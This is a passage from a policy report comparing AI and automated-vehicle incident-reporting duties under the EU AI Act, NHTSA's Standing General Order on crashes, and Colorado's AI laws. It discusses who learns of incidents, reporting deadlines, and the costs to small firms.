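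The guidance also appears to be unfinished. The Act required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published only a draft, on 26 September, and accepted comments until 7 November. In *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025), Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026. The Commission still listed the guidance as under preparation when it proposed the omnibus, and it does not seem to have published a final text since. The 24-hour limits are therefore proposals about how to read the Act, and the Commission may change them.

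### The developer-only duty for general-purpose models

The reporting duty for general-purpose models is already in force. Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable general-purpose models, to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Providers report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face breach would fall under this duty if the Act covered that incident.

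| | High-risk systems | General-purpose models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 26(5) and 73 | 55(1)(c) |
| Who must report | Deployers and providers | Providers of the models |
| Recipient | National authority, or the AI Office for some providers | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline for the provider | 2, 10 or 15 days | "Without undue delay"; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the Code of Practice |
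| Starting date | Deployers: December 2027 or August 2028; providers: disputed | August 2025, or August 2027 for models already on the market by then |

"Without undue delay" is vague, so the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code for model providers, sets fixed reporting deadlines for its signatories. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) lists two days for an infrastructure disruption, five for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. Article 73 has no equivalent to the five-day deadline.

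A signatory's report under the Code also contains much more information than California's short form. It covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the root cause, what the company has done or plans to do, and what it recommends that the AI Office do. Signatories keep the documents for five years. A company might hesitate to put so much in writing, but under the Commission's reporting template a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal.

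Article 55 requires model providers to "keep track of" incidents as well as report them. A provider in the EU that ignored complaints or arranged not to receive them might therefore be breaking the law even if it had discovered no incident, whereas California's duty begins when a developer discovers one. The EU's tracking duty partly addresses wilful blindness, but it doesn't give providers access to evidence that only their customers hold.

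The Code binds only its signatories, so it can at most give other companies a channel for reporting serious incidents. *Global AI Governance Overview* nonetheless describes it as requiring downstream companies and users to report these incidents to the signatory or the AI Office. A deployer's legal duty to report depends on whether it uses a high-risk system, not on how capable the underlying model is.

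The two duties also leave a gap when the recruitment software runs on a large company's model. The haulage company informs the software firm, and the software firm reports to the national authority. Article 25(4) requires a written agreement under which the model company supplies the information and technical access that the software firm needs to comply with the Act, but it does not require the software firm to tell the model company about incidents. If the bias came from the model, the model company might not hear about it, even though hundreds of other products could have the same fault. The Commission is better placed to link incidents in different products to the same model, because national authorities must immediately notify it of every serious incident.

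### Whether the provider should hear first

Article 26(5) of the EU AI Act requires deployers to inform the provider of a serious incident before they inform the market surveillance authority. The Act sets no waiting period between the two reports, so a deployer could email the provider at nine o'clock and the authority a minute later.

The greater risk is that the provider influences what the authority hears. The provider could lose customers or face claims from rejected applicants, so when the haulage company calls, it might blame the company's settings, or promise a repair and ask the company to delay reporting until the provider knows more. A small company that relies on the software may accept this and decide that it has not identified a serious incident. Its legal duty would not change, but nobody outside the two firms would know it had one.

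Alternatively, deployers could notify the authority and the provider at the same time. One reason to inform the authority early is that AI systems that are causing harm can be hard to halt. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, attributes part of the difficulty to several companies controlling different parts of an AI agent. For example, the deployer can cut off the agent's access to other software, while the model's provider can stop the model from answering. An authority that hears early has a better chance of getting both to act. Perez also found that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of 1,213 incidents coded by two language models. This shows that harmful systems often keep running, but not that earlier notice to an authority would have stopped them.

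A provider that hears of a problem quickly can withdraw a faulty update from all its customers at once, which no single deployer can do, and it may recognise a problem that it has already seen elsewhere. Prompt notice to the provider also serves two aims of reporting listed in the Commission's draft, early warning and timely corrective measures. If deployers notified the provider and the authority simultaneously, the provider would hear just as soon and would lose only the chance to comment before the authority knew.

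That chance has some value to the authority, because a provider can filter out false alarms. The Commission worries about reports that need no action, and a national authority with few staff would otherwise have more of them to read. At Microsoft, reports made by people had a low rate of false alarms, which suggests that the problem may be manageable, although a haulage company's staff would probably be wrong more often than engineers and cloud customers.

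If a deployer has reason to think that using a system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, Article 26(5) of the Act requires it to stop using the system and to inform the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay, in no particular order. Oddly, once somebody has been harmed, the deployer must inform the provider first and the authority later. Removing the words "first" and "then" from the rule on serious incidents would add no burden for deployers and would let the authority compare the deployer's original account with the provider's later one.

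Defenders of the present rule can answer that the authority gets both accounts, because the deployer must inform both the authority and the provider. This is an advantage over California's law, which requires only developers to report. But it works only if deployers do notify the authority, and the draft does not make clear whether the 24 hours apply to that notice or only to the one sent to the provider.

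### Judging what caused the harm

A deployer has to inform others only once it has "identified" a serious incident, which requires connecting a harm to an AI system. The Commission's draft treats the connection as sufficient if the harm probably would not have happened without the malfunction. Indirect causes also count. For example, if software misreads a scan and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment, the software has indirectly caused the harm.

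The draft then excludes harm that results from wrong and unexpected use or from unexpected errors by the people using the system. In the recruitment example, the company would need to know whether the update introduced the bias or one of its managers told the software to penalise gaps in employment, and it may not be able to tell. It also has an incentive to blame the software rather than admit its own mistake, because doing so may help it defend against a discrimination claim.

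Fundamental rights raise a further difficulty because the draft covers only large-scale interference with them. Suppose an employer receives applications from 20 men and 20 women, and the software selects eight of the men and five of the women. The difference could easily be chance. If 500 employers had the same result, the software would have selected 4,000 of 10,000 men and 2,500 of 10,000 women, a difference that chance could not explain. Only the provider is likely to see the combined figures, so it may find this kind of incident easiest to detect, even though every rejection took place at a deployer. A deployer could more easily detect the problem in the maternity leave example because the software rejected everyone in the group.

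The omnibus makes it somewhat easier for companies to look for such patterns. Checking for ethnic bias usually means processing data on ethnicity, which EU privacy law restricts. The original Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to process such data in exceptional cases, and since July 2026 deployers of those systems can too, subject to the same safeguards. The new article expressly creates no obligation to look for bias, so it does not address the deployer's incentive to avoid examining the data.

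The Act doesn't require companies to prove causation before they report. A provider needs only a reasonable likelihood of a causal link, and after a death a suspicion is enough. Whichever party has the duty to file can begin with an incomplete report. A deployer that is unsure whether it has seen a serious incident may also have enough evidence to report a risk, which has a lower threshold. But it must then stop using the system, which a company in the middle of hiring may be reluctant to do. The final guidance could help by telling deployers to inform the provider and the authority as soon as they reasonably suspect a link, and leaving the provider to determine the cause.

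### The cost to small deployers

Article 26(5) has no size threshold, so a dental practice that screens job applicants with AI would have the same duty as a multinational. The EU has therefore chosen the option that lost money in the invented example, where every deployer had to set up a reporting procedure.

The comparison may be too harsh, because informing somebody costs little. The deployer does not have to complete the provider's template or investigate the cause, and the provider's contact details should be in the instructions. A practice that spent an hour a year on this would stay well below the $750 break-even cost for covering small deployers. But the same article also requires deployers to monitor the system in line with the provider's instructions, a continuing expense that depends largely on what the provider writes.

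Most of the omnibus's relief for small companies goes to providers. Small providers can use simplified technical documentation and quality management systems, and they get priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies test AI under an authority's supervision. Some of this relief now extends to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise. For deployers, the omnibus softens the duty to train staff in the use of AI and requires the Commission to write guidelines on Article 26 with particular attention to smaller companies. The omnibus does not exempt anyone from reporting incidents or give small deployers more time to report.

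Small companies face lower maximum fines. The usual maximum for a deployer that breaches Article 26 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two, and the omnibus extends this rule to small mid-caps. If the haulage company had a turnover of €4 million, its maximum fine would be €120,000.

Companies that already report incidents under other laws complain that one failure can require several reports. A bank whose AI system exposed customers' data could have to file one report under data-protection law and another under financial law. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), the Commission has proposed a single entry point for incident reports under data-protection, cybersecurity and financial law. The AI Act is not among these laws, so the bank might still have to file any AI Act report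 separately.

The heaviest burden on a small deployer comes from the rule on unreachable providers. If the haulage company discovers the problem on a Friday evening and emails a ten-person firm that is closed for the weekend, the firm would count as "unreachable" from Saturday evening, because the draft makes no allowance for weekends. The company would then take on the provider's duties to report, investigate and correct the fault, without access to the software's code or training data. The Act applies these duties only "mutatis mutandis", with the necessary changes, so an authority would presumably accept a report of what the company knew and a decision to stop using the software. The draft does not confirm this or explain whether the duties return to the provider when it answers on Monday morning.

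## Crash reports from manufacturers and operators under NHTSA's standing order

The EU has postponed most of its rules on high-risk systems, but companies in the United States have been reporting crashes of automated vehicles since 2021 under NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01. The order binds both manufacturers and operators, and it has produced several years of evidence about who learns of incidents and what it costs to report them.

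NHTSA knew little about such crashes before then. Manufacturers sent it quarterly reports, but they had to report a death only if somebody had already alleged a defect, according to NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), a filing that justifies the order's paperwork. The reports did not show whether a vehicle had automated driving, and operators that were not also manufacturers reported nothing.

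NHTSA did not need a new law to require crash reports from both manufacturers and operators, because a federal statute already allowed it to order "any person" to file reports. It used that power in *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021), which it addressed to each manufacturer and operator on an attached list. It served the order on 108 companies on 29 June 2021, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The list now has 106 names, including BMW, Bosch, Nvidia and little-known firms such as Mozee and Box Bot.

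### Which companies the order binds, and until when

The order covers two technologies. An automated driving system, such as a robotaxi's, can do all the driving in at least some circumstances. A "Level 2" driver-assistance system, such as Ford's BlueCruise, steers and controls speed at the same time, but the driver has to keep watching the road.

Manufacturers must report crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance, but operators must report only those involving automated driving. A delivery company with a fleet of driver-assistance cars, like a private motorist, has no duty to report a crash under the order. The order is therefore deployer-inclusive for automated driving and developer-only for driver assistance.

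NHTSA has amended the order three times. The first amendment, NHTSA's *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021), only moved reporting to a new website and form. The second took effect in May 2023. It gave companies five days to report less serious crashes and revised the definition of when a system is "engaged" (Walters and Watkins, 2023, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*). The third amendment, which cut the requirements substantially, took effect on 16 June 2025. It runs for three years from its issue on 24 April 2025, so the reporting duty should last until April 2028 unless NHTSA changes it again. In May 2026 the agency decided to keep the order in its current form and said it planned to make it a permanent regulation.

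A federal agency needs approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to collect information from the public, and OMB approved the crash reports in March 2023 for three years. On 4 March 2026, NHTSA proposed to extend a "currently approved" collection (*Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment*, 2026). By 26 May, it was asking to reinstate a "previously approved" one (*Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget*, 2026), which suggests that the approval had lapsed in between. It isn't clear whether OMB has since renewed it.

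The gap could matter because nobody has to answer a federal request for information that lacks a valid approval number. A company that NHTSA fined for failing to report a crash during the gap might use this as a defence. But the order itself has not expired, and NHTSA treats it as binding. Companies evidently kept reporting, since NHTSA's published data run to 15 May 2026.

### What triggers a report

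A crash is reportable only if it happened on a public road and the system was engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash. A failed attempt to switch the system on also counts. NHTSA justifies the 30-second window by saying that control takes time to pass between car and driver, and that drivers can be confused about whether they or the car is driving. Without the window, a crash would not be reportable if the car handed back control two seconds before impact.

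The order defines a crash broadly. If a robotaxi brakes for no reason and the driver behind swerves into a lamp-post, the robotaxi has been involved in a crash even though it touched nothing. An allegation that it contributed is enough. NHTSA chose an objective test so that companies wouldn't have to decide whether the automation was at fault. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, by contrast, a provider has to report only if there is at least a reasonable likelihood of a causal link.

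The deadline depends on the result of the crash and the type of system.

| Result of the crash | Automated driving | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, or somebody taken to hospital for treatment | 5 days | 5 days |
| Pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | 5 days | 5 days |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 5 days | 5 days |
| Tow-away of any vehicle | 5 days | No report |
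| Only property damage, probably above $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Only property damage of $1,000 or less, if the automated vehicle crashed alone or struck something | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Only property damage of $1,000 or less, if another vehicle struck the automated one | No report | No report |

The deadline runs from when the company receives "notice" of a crash, not from when the crash happens. Notice includes unverified allegations from any source inside or outside the company. Suppose a robotaxi passenger emails the company on a Monday to say that the car hit a bollard and she went to hospital by ambulance. The company has five days to report, including weekends, so it must report by Saturday even if it doubts her story. If it later learns materially different information, for example about the worst injury, it must update the report by the 15th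 of the following month.

The order does not require a company to look for crashes. NHTSA confirms on the web page where it publishes the data, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, that a company doesn't have to investigate a crash further after reporting it.

### Robotaxis and privately owned cars

Robotaxis usually have several sensors and cameras and send detailed data back to their companies, so the companies can generally report crashes promptly. NHTSA expects companies to update only 4% of their five-day reports on automated driving, compared with 9% for driver assistance. It also allows no time for training new companies in the order's requirements, because it assumes firms working on automated driving already monitor all their crashes.

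If the vehicles report their own crashes, the developer and the operator will often both know about them. NHTSA considers both likely to have notice when, for example, an operator runs a developer's test fleet. In such cases, requiring the operator to report may add few crashes that the developer would have missed. NHTSA's estimates combine operators with manufacturers, so they don't show how many crashes the operator's duty adds.

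Until June 2025, the manufacturer and the operator both had to report the same crash. Now one report is enough unless the other company has materially different information, though each is still responsible for making sure the crash is reported. NHTSA found that the duplicate reports had little investigative value and sometimes made it unclear whether there had been a second crash.

The manufacturer of a privately owned car may never learn that it crashed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, examined two fatal crashes in early 2024 in which Ford Mustang Mach-E cars using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles. NTSB (2026) found that emergency services received a call about a minute after the San Antonio crash, while Ford found out 13 days later, when its staff saw the driver's post on an online owners' forum. Ford reported the crash to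 NHTSA the next day, within the one-day deadline that then applied.

The second crash killed two people in Philadelphia. The Ford called emergency services automatically, but the crash data it sent to the company did not show whether BlueCruise was on. Ford learned of the crash about a month later, when NTSB investigators contacted it.

Ford collected telematics data from its customers' cars, but it had designed its programmes to evaluate BlueCruise rather than to detect crashes. One programme recorded part of the San Antonio journey but stopped about five and a half minutes before the collision. None transmitted whether an airbag had deployed, which would have been the simplest sign of a reportable crash.

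The police knew about both crashes long before Ford did. But according to NTSB, without Ford's help neither the police nor its own investigators could have established that BlueCruise was on. The hospital in the discharge-letter example has the same difficulty.

Ford's other reports show how much it depends on its customers to learn of crashes. It filed 35 between July 2021 and December 2025, and the source is known for 24 of them. Drivers or their representatives were the source for 16. Only two list telematics as the source, and neither is a clear case of Ford detecting a customer's crash on its own. One involved a system Ford was still testing, and in the other, the driver reported the crash, according to the description.

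### Why the counts do not rank manufacturers

Over the same period, Tesla reported 2,439 driver-assistance crashes, about 85% of the total. The next highest figure was 99, and nine carmakers reported fewer than ten each.

Much of the difference probably comes from telematics. NTSB found that 83% of Tesla's reports gave telematics as the source, and the board's figures imply that the share for all other manufacturers together was about a quarter. A lack of driver assistance in other companies' cars can't explain the gap, because more than half of the 2023 models from nine large manufacturers other than Tesla could steer within a lane and control their speed.

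In a hypothetical case, two manufacturers' cars are each involved in 100 reportable crashes a year. The first manufacturer receives data from its cars and learns of 95 crashes, while the second relies on complaints and learns of 10. Both comply fully with the order by reporting every crash they know of, but the first appears to have nearly ten times as many crashes.

NHTSA warns against assuming that its crash data are statistically representative of all crashes. A manufacturer with good telematics may report more crashes simply because it knows about more, while one without it may learn of crashes only from customers, days or weeks later. Some customers never mention that the driving automation system was on, so the manufacturer may have no reason to report the crash.

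Even complete reports would not show which system is safest. Companies don't have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel, so a high crash count may only mean that people use a system a lot. Tesla's drivers may well use driver assistance more than Ford's do, which would explain part of the gap. The NTSB recommended in 2017 that NHTSA require manufacturers to report distances driven with automation on. NHTSA declined to add mileage to the order in 2026, saying that the reports are meant to give early warning of defects, not to produce scorecards.

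The order at least makes the problem visible. California keeps incident reports confidential, but NHTSA publishes most of each crash report, including the name of the company and how it learned of the crash, so the NTSB could compare manufacturers. Companies may ask NHTSA to withhold only three items: the software version, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. In its comments to the agency, the consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) objected to withholding the written account because it can be valuable for understanding how a crash occurred.

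### Making manufacturers find out

A notice-based duty gives manufacturers little reason to improve their telematics. In the hypothetical case, the first manufacturer looks more dangerous, has more reports to write and gives NHTSA more grounds to investigate it. Manufacturers have other reasons to want the data, such as improving their software, but Ford's programmes show that data collected for that purpose may not reveal crashes.

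Consumer Reports calls the order's reliance on notice a significant weakness. It wants NHTSA to make clear that manufacturers technically able to receive data from their vehicles, or to monitor their performance, must identify and report incidents. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) recommends that NHTSA require new cars with Level 2 systems to notify their manufacturer of any crash that is reportable under the order.

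The NTSB's version would be easier to enforce, because an inspector can check whether a car sends the signal. Under Consumer Reports' version, lawyers could argue about what a manufacturer could have known. Ford, for example, could receive a car's speed but not the state of its airbags, and it lets owners opt out of sharing data. But the NTSB's recommendation would apply only to new cars, while a wider legal duty could also cover connected cars already on the road.

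NHTSA kept its definition of notice in May 2026, pointing out that the definition is not limited to telematics. That addresses a company that disregards a forum post, but not Consumer Reports' complaint that a company can arrange to receive very little information. According to ArcaMax, Ford told reporters that it would take the NTSB's recommendations "under serious consideration" and stressed that the investigation had found no quality defects in BlueCruise.

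NHTSA could also require drivers to report crashes, since they are at the scene and usually know whether the system was on. But millions of cars have driver assistance, and few of their owners would know about such a duty. Some would be too badly hurt to comply, and others might blame the car for their own mistakes. Drivers can already complain to NHTSA voluntarily, yet only two of Ford's 35 reports list such a complaint as the source. Having cars send the manufacturer a short message after a crash would be more reliable, and probably much cheaper than educating millions of drivers. For driver assistance, the developer may therefore be the least-cost detector, provided that its cars send the right data.

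### The dispute over the 2025 cuts

In late 2024 Reuters reported that a transition team for the incoming president had recommended scrapping the order. NHTSA kept it but reduced its requirements. The third amendment extended the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes from one day to five, and companies no longer had to report a driver-assistance crash if the only criterion it met was that a vehicle was towed. The amendment also set the $1,000 threshold, shortened the form and ended the monthly reports that companies had to file even when they had no crashes.

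Companies had complained that the one-day deadline forced them to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, and that rushed reports were more likely to contain errors. NHTSA largely agreed. Its follow-up often began several days after a report arrived, and most companies contacted it directly after a particularly noteworthy crash anyway.

In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025), Consumer Reports welcomed the order's survival but called the amendment a "major missed opportunity". It argued that many companies had drastically underreported crashes and that the changes did nothing to make their data more complete.

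The industry mainly wanted reporting to be less burdensome once a company knew of a crash, while Consumer Reports worried mainly about crashes that companies never reported. Extending the deadline by four days seems a small loss when a manufacturer takes two weeks or a month to hear of a death.

The change to tow-aways is harder to defend. A manufacturer no longer has to report a crash in which a car using driver assistance drifts into a barrier and has to be towed, if no airbags deploy and nobody goes to hospital. The same fault at a higher speed might kill somebody. NHTSA explains that it kept the types of report that had most informed its investigations, and that reports of minor "fender benders" were less likely to be useful, but a crash that leaves a car undriveable is more than a fender bender. The agency's better argument is that a Level 2 system shares the driving with a person, so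 a crash is weaker evidence about the software than it would be in a robotaxi.

In 2026 one commenter asked NHTSA to drop driver assistance from the order. The agency refused because those reports had informed numerous investigations. It also declined to require reports of near misses, which would have increased the burden on companies.

### What the reports cost

NHTSA's 2026 filings contain the best official estimate of what an AI-related reporting duty costs. The agency expects 110 companies to file 9,574 reports a year. It estimates that each report takes an engineer one hour and an engineering manager, a lawyer and a computer manager 20 minutes each. At an average labour cost of $126.29 an hour, those two hours cost about $253.

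| Type of report | Companies | Reports per company | Hours per company | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver assistance, first report | 43 | 86 | 172 | 7,396 |
| Driver assistance, update | 43 | 8 | 16 | 688 |
| Automated driving, five-day report | 67 | 42 | 84 | 5,628 |
| Automated driving, update | 67 | 2 | 4 | 268 |
| Automated driving, monthly report | 67 | 39 | 78 | 5,226 |
| Setting up new accounts | 4 | – | 0.5 | 2 |
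| Total | 110 | – | – | 19,208 |

The total cost is about $2.43 million a year. An equal split among 110 companies would give each one 87 reports, 175 hours and $22,000 a year. Manufacturers of driver-assistance systems would average 188 hours, or about $23,700, and automated-driving companies 166 hours, or about $21,000.

Few companies are likely to be near these averages. If Tesla continued to file 85% of the first reports on driver assistance, it would file about 3,150 a year and spend roughly $795,000 doing so. The other 42 manufacturers would each file about 13, which would take 26 hours and cost $3,300.

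The estimates could be too low or too high. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade group, and others questioned them, and NHTSA accepted that some crashes take longer to report but said that many are straightforward. The form's standard notice, however, gives about 30 minutes as the time needed to complete and submit it. If reporting took no other work, the annual cost would be about $600,000.

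The forecast of 3,704 first reports a year on driver assistance also looks high compared with the NTSB's figures, which imply about 2,900 crashes in total over the first four and a half years. NHTSA called the forecast high-end in March 2026, but by May it said the number of reports received under the revised order was consistent with the forecast. Either reporting has increased sharply or the true burden is lower than the estimate.

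NHTSA puts the previous burden at 31,319 hours, so the new estimate is about 39% lower. The cuts account for part of the fall, but the agency also credits companies' experience and its own better estimates. The size of the reduction is uncertain, because another answer in the same filing gives it as 30,220.5 hours.

More importantly, these figures cover the cost of writing reports but not the cost of learning about crashes. NHTSA says it is not aware of any costs beyond labour. That is reasonable for a robotaxi company, which would monitor its fleet anyway, but not for a carmaker that had to fit transmitters under the NTSB's recommendation. A hospital or an employer that had to start checking its AI system's output would also face costs that these figures don't include.

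NHTSA also estimates that its analysts will spend 15 minutes each on three-quarters of the reports and an average of two hours each on the rest. That adds up to 6,582 hours a year, the working time of three or four people, at a cost of about $708,000. The estimate covers only the first screening, not investigations. Even so, it suggests that an authority doesn't need a large staff to read thousands of reports, at least when the reports follow a standard form and describe something as concrete as a crash. Reports of biased hiring software would probably take longer.

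### Small firms on a list of names

The order has no size threshold, so a start-up with three shuttles has the same duties as a large carmaker. A firm's reporting costs depend mainly on how many crashes it has, unlike the fixed $3,000 per deployer in the invented example. A firm with three crashes a year would spend about six hours and $760 on reports, and a firm with none would spend nothing. Before June 2025, a firm with no crashes would have had to file 12 monthly reports a year saying so, but NHTSA has abolished that requirement.

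NHTSA says earlier comments suggested that small firms may also need less time for each report, which fits its view that these firms run small fleets and watch them closely. However, the maximum penalties are the same for every company and would hurt a start-up far more than BMW.

NHTSA serves its order on individually named companies, which spares small firms the work of determining whether they must report. Under a general law such as the EU AI Act, a dental practice has to work out for itself whether its recruitment software is high-risk. NHTSA can also excuse companies one at a time, and it has told a limited number on the list that they can stop reporting because they are not currently doing anything the order covers.

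The drawback is that a new robotaxi firm has no duty under the order until NHTSA finds it, adds it to the list and serves it, even if its vehicles have already been in crashes. NHTSA expects to add only about four companies a year, so it can probably keep up. A health regulator that tried to name every clinic using AI would have a much longer list to maintain.

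## Duties on organisations that use AI in Colorado, South Korea, Brazil and Japan

In 2024 Colorado passed a general law that would have made businesses of every size report discrimination by the AI systems they used. Unlike NHTSA, the state did not specify by name which companies would have to report. The legislature replaced the law two years later and dropped the reporting duty. South Korea, Brazil and Japan have taken a narrower approach. They ask financial companies, courts and government bodies to report AI incidents through the institutions that already oversee those organisations.

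### Colorado's two notices

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI systems that make important decisions about people, or are a substantial factor in making them, in fields such as employment, lending, housing and health care. It dealt only with "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful treatment or effects that disfavour people because of a protected characteristic such as age, race, sex or disability. It would not have covered other harms, such as those from a wrong dose in a discharge letter.

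Developers and deployers each had to notify the state's Attorney General, but on different terms.

| | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the duty | Its own testing shows that a system in use has caused discrimination or probably has, or a deployer sends it a credible report of discrimination | It discovers that a system has caused discrimination |
| What it discloses | Known or foreseeable risks of discrimination from the system's intended uses | The discovery |
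| Who receives it | The Attorney General and all known deployers and other developers of the system | The Attorney General |
| Time limit | Without unreasonable delay, and within 90 days | Without unreasonable delay, and within 90 days |

Suppose the haulage company from the EU example were in Colorado and found that its recruitment software rejected every applicant who mentioned maternity leave. It would have had to tell the Attorney General but not the software firm, whereas the EU Act makes deployers tell the provider first. Only the developer had to warn other customers, so they might not have been warned if the haulage company didn't tell it. If the haulage company waited 90 days to tell the software firm, the firm could have taken up to 90 more to warn them. Over those 180 days, a customer screening 100 applicants a week would have put about 2,600 people through the faulty software.

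The deployer's duty also began later than the developer's. A developer had to act on a reasonable likelihood of discrimination, but a deployer only had to act once it discovered that the system "has caused" discrimination. Since the definition covered only unlawful discrimination, the deployer had to determine whether a difference in treatment was unlawful as well as whether the system had caused it. A manager who sees that the software selects fewer women than men doesn't yet know whether the difference is unlawful, and may choose not to investigate.

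Under SB 24-205, a deployer would have been reporting possible lawbreaking to the Attorney General, the only official who could enforce the act. A company could defend itself by showing that it had found and cured a violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and that it otherwise followed a recognised risk-management framework. This resembles Arlen and Kraakman's proposal to treat firms that look for problems more leniently. But the defence applied only to actions by the Attorney General, so a rejected applicant could still have sued under other discrimination laws. The act also exempted impact assessments demanded by the Attorney General from public-records requests, but not deployers' notices.

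### Relief for firms with fewer than 50 employees

SB 24-205 excused small deployers from running a risk-management programme, assessing the impact of each system, and publishing a website statement about the systems they used. Workforce Bulletin's *Colorado's Historic SB 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI* lists the same three exemptions. Small deployers, even those with five employees, would still have had to send the notice to the Attorney General.

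To qualify for the exemption, a deployer had to have fewer than 50 full-time equivalent employees and could not train the system on its own data. It also had to use the system as the developer intended and give consumers any suitable impact assessment the developer had supplied. The haulage company, with 60 employees, would have been too large. The ten-person software firm would not have qualified either, because the exemption covered only deployers.

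The legislature had exempted small deployers from the most expensive duties but still required them to report any discrimination they discovered, which costs nothing until they discover some. The exemption also covered a duty, contained in the rules on impact assessments, to review each system every year to make sure that it was not discriminating. Small deployers would therefore have had to report discrimination without having to check for it, which would have encouraged them not to look.

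Other parts of the law might have revealed some cases. Small deployers still owed consumers reasonable care. They also had to offer rejected applicants an appeal and tell them the main reasons for the decision and how much the AI had contributed to it. An applicant who learned that a gap for maternity leave had counted against her would probably have complained.

A yearly review would have revealed little at many small firms, because an employer that fills five jobs a year makes too few decisions to show any but the crudest bias. But headcount is a poor guide to how many decisions a firm makes. A letting agency with 12 staff might screen 10,000 tenants a year, while a factory with 300 workers might hire 20 people. A threshold based on the number of people a system assesses would have required a review from the agency but not the factory.

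The EU's relief for small firms likewise leaves their duty to report incidents in place. Colorado's version shows that lawmakers can spare firms the cost of a compliance programme and still require them to report, although a firm without a programme is less likely to find anything to report.

### How the notices disappeared

The notice duties were due to begin on 1 February 2026. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025) moved the date to 30 June 2026, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 28 August 2025 (Colorado Legislative Council Staff, *SB 25B-004*, 2025). Another bill before the General Assembly would have postponed the rules to August 2027, limited them to decisions about employment and public safety, and exempted some businesses.

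Elon Musk's xAI sued in April 2026 to stop Colorado from enforcing its AI law. The company argued that the term "algorithmic discrimination" was unconstitutionally vague, according to CFO Dive. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April.

Legislators introduced a replacement four days later. The Senate first passed it by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's bill page, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Polis signed it on 14 May. Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader, sponsored both laws and described the first to CBS News (2026) as "pretty aggressive".

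The new text, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), drops the two notices to the Attorney General and the concept of algorithmic discrimination they depended on. It has no exemption based on the number of employees.

SB 26-189 repeals most of the old law only on 1 January 2027. Read literally, this leaves the 2024 notice duties in force for the second half of 2026, so a deployer that discovered discrimination in July might have owed the Attorney General a notice by October. In practice, the duties seem to have had no effect. In *A view from DC*, published that November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) calls the old law "never implemented".

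From January 2027, deployers must instead inform the people their systems assess. They must disclose that they use such a system and, within 30 days of an adverse decision, explain in plain language what part the system played. The person can ask for wrong data to be corrected and, where commercially reasonable, for a human to reconsider the decision. Developers must tell deployers about known risks, material updates and changes to a system's stated limitations. Developers and deployers must both keep records for three years.

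People learn from these notices that software was involved, but each applicant sees only her own rejection. An employer's reviewer who receives 40 appeals from mothers could see the pattern, but the new law doesn't require the reviewer to tell the Attorney General or the developer. Investigators can use the records once somebody complains. The Attorney General's annual report, which starts in 2028, will give the number of enforcement actions and of opportunities companies received to correct violations, so readers will learn little from it about how often these systems discriminate.

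### The argument over cost

The new law followed several years of negotiation. According to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*, one side wanted more regulation to protect consumers, while the other feared significant costs for companies with employees or customers in the state. Many in the technology industry warned that companies would avoid Colorado. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* attributes the narrower law to criticism that the original duties would stifle innovation, a concern that CFO Dive reports Polis and other state officials shared.

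These objections applied to the whole law, and they are much stronger against yearly assessments and risk programmes than against the notice. NHTSA puts the labour cost of a crash report at about $253. Even if a notice of discrimination took ten times as much work, it would cost about $2,500, and only a firm that had found discrimination would pay. A small firm might spend more on a lawyer, because filing the notice would mean admitting to unlawful conduct. That is a better argument against the notice, but it supports a confidential channel or a milder penalty at least as well as repeal.

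Nobody has published an official estimate of what either law would cost businesses. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complains on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, that Colorado's Department of Law has produced no quantitative analysis for its rules under the new law. The Chamber wants the rules to apply no earlier than 12 months after the department publishes the final version, or to begin in stages. The department has said only that the Attorney General will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", and Crenshaw points out that this promise does not bind future decisions. In the same consultation, EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, joined the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay in calling for stronger rules.

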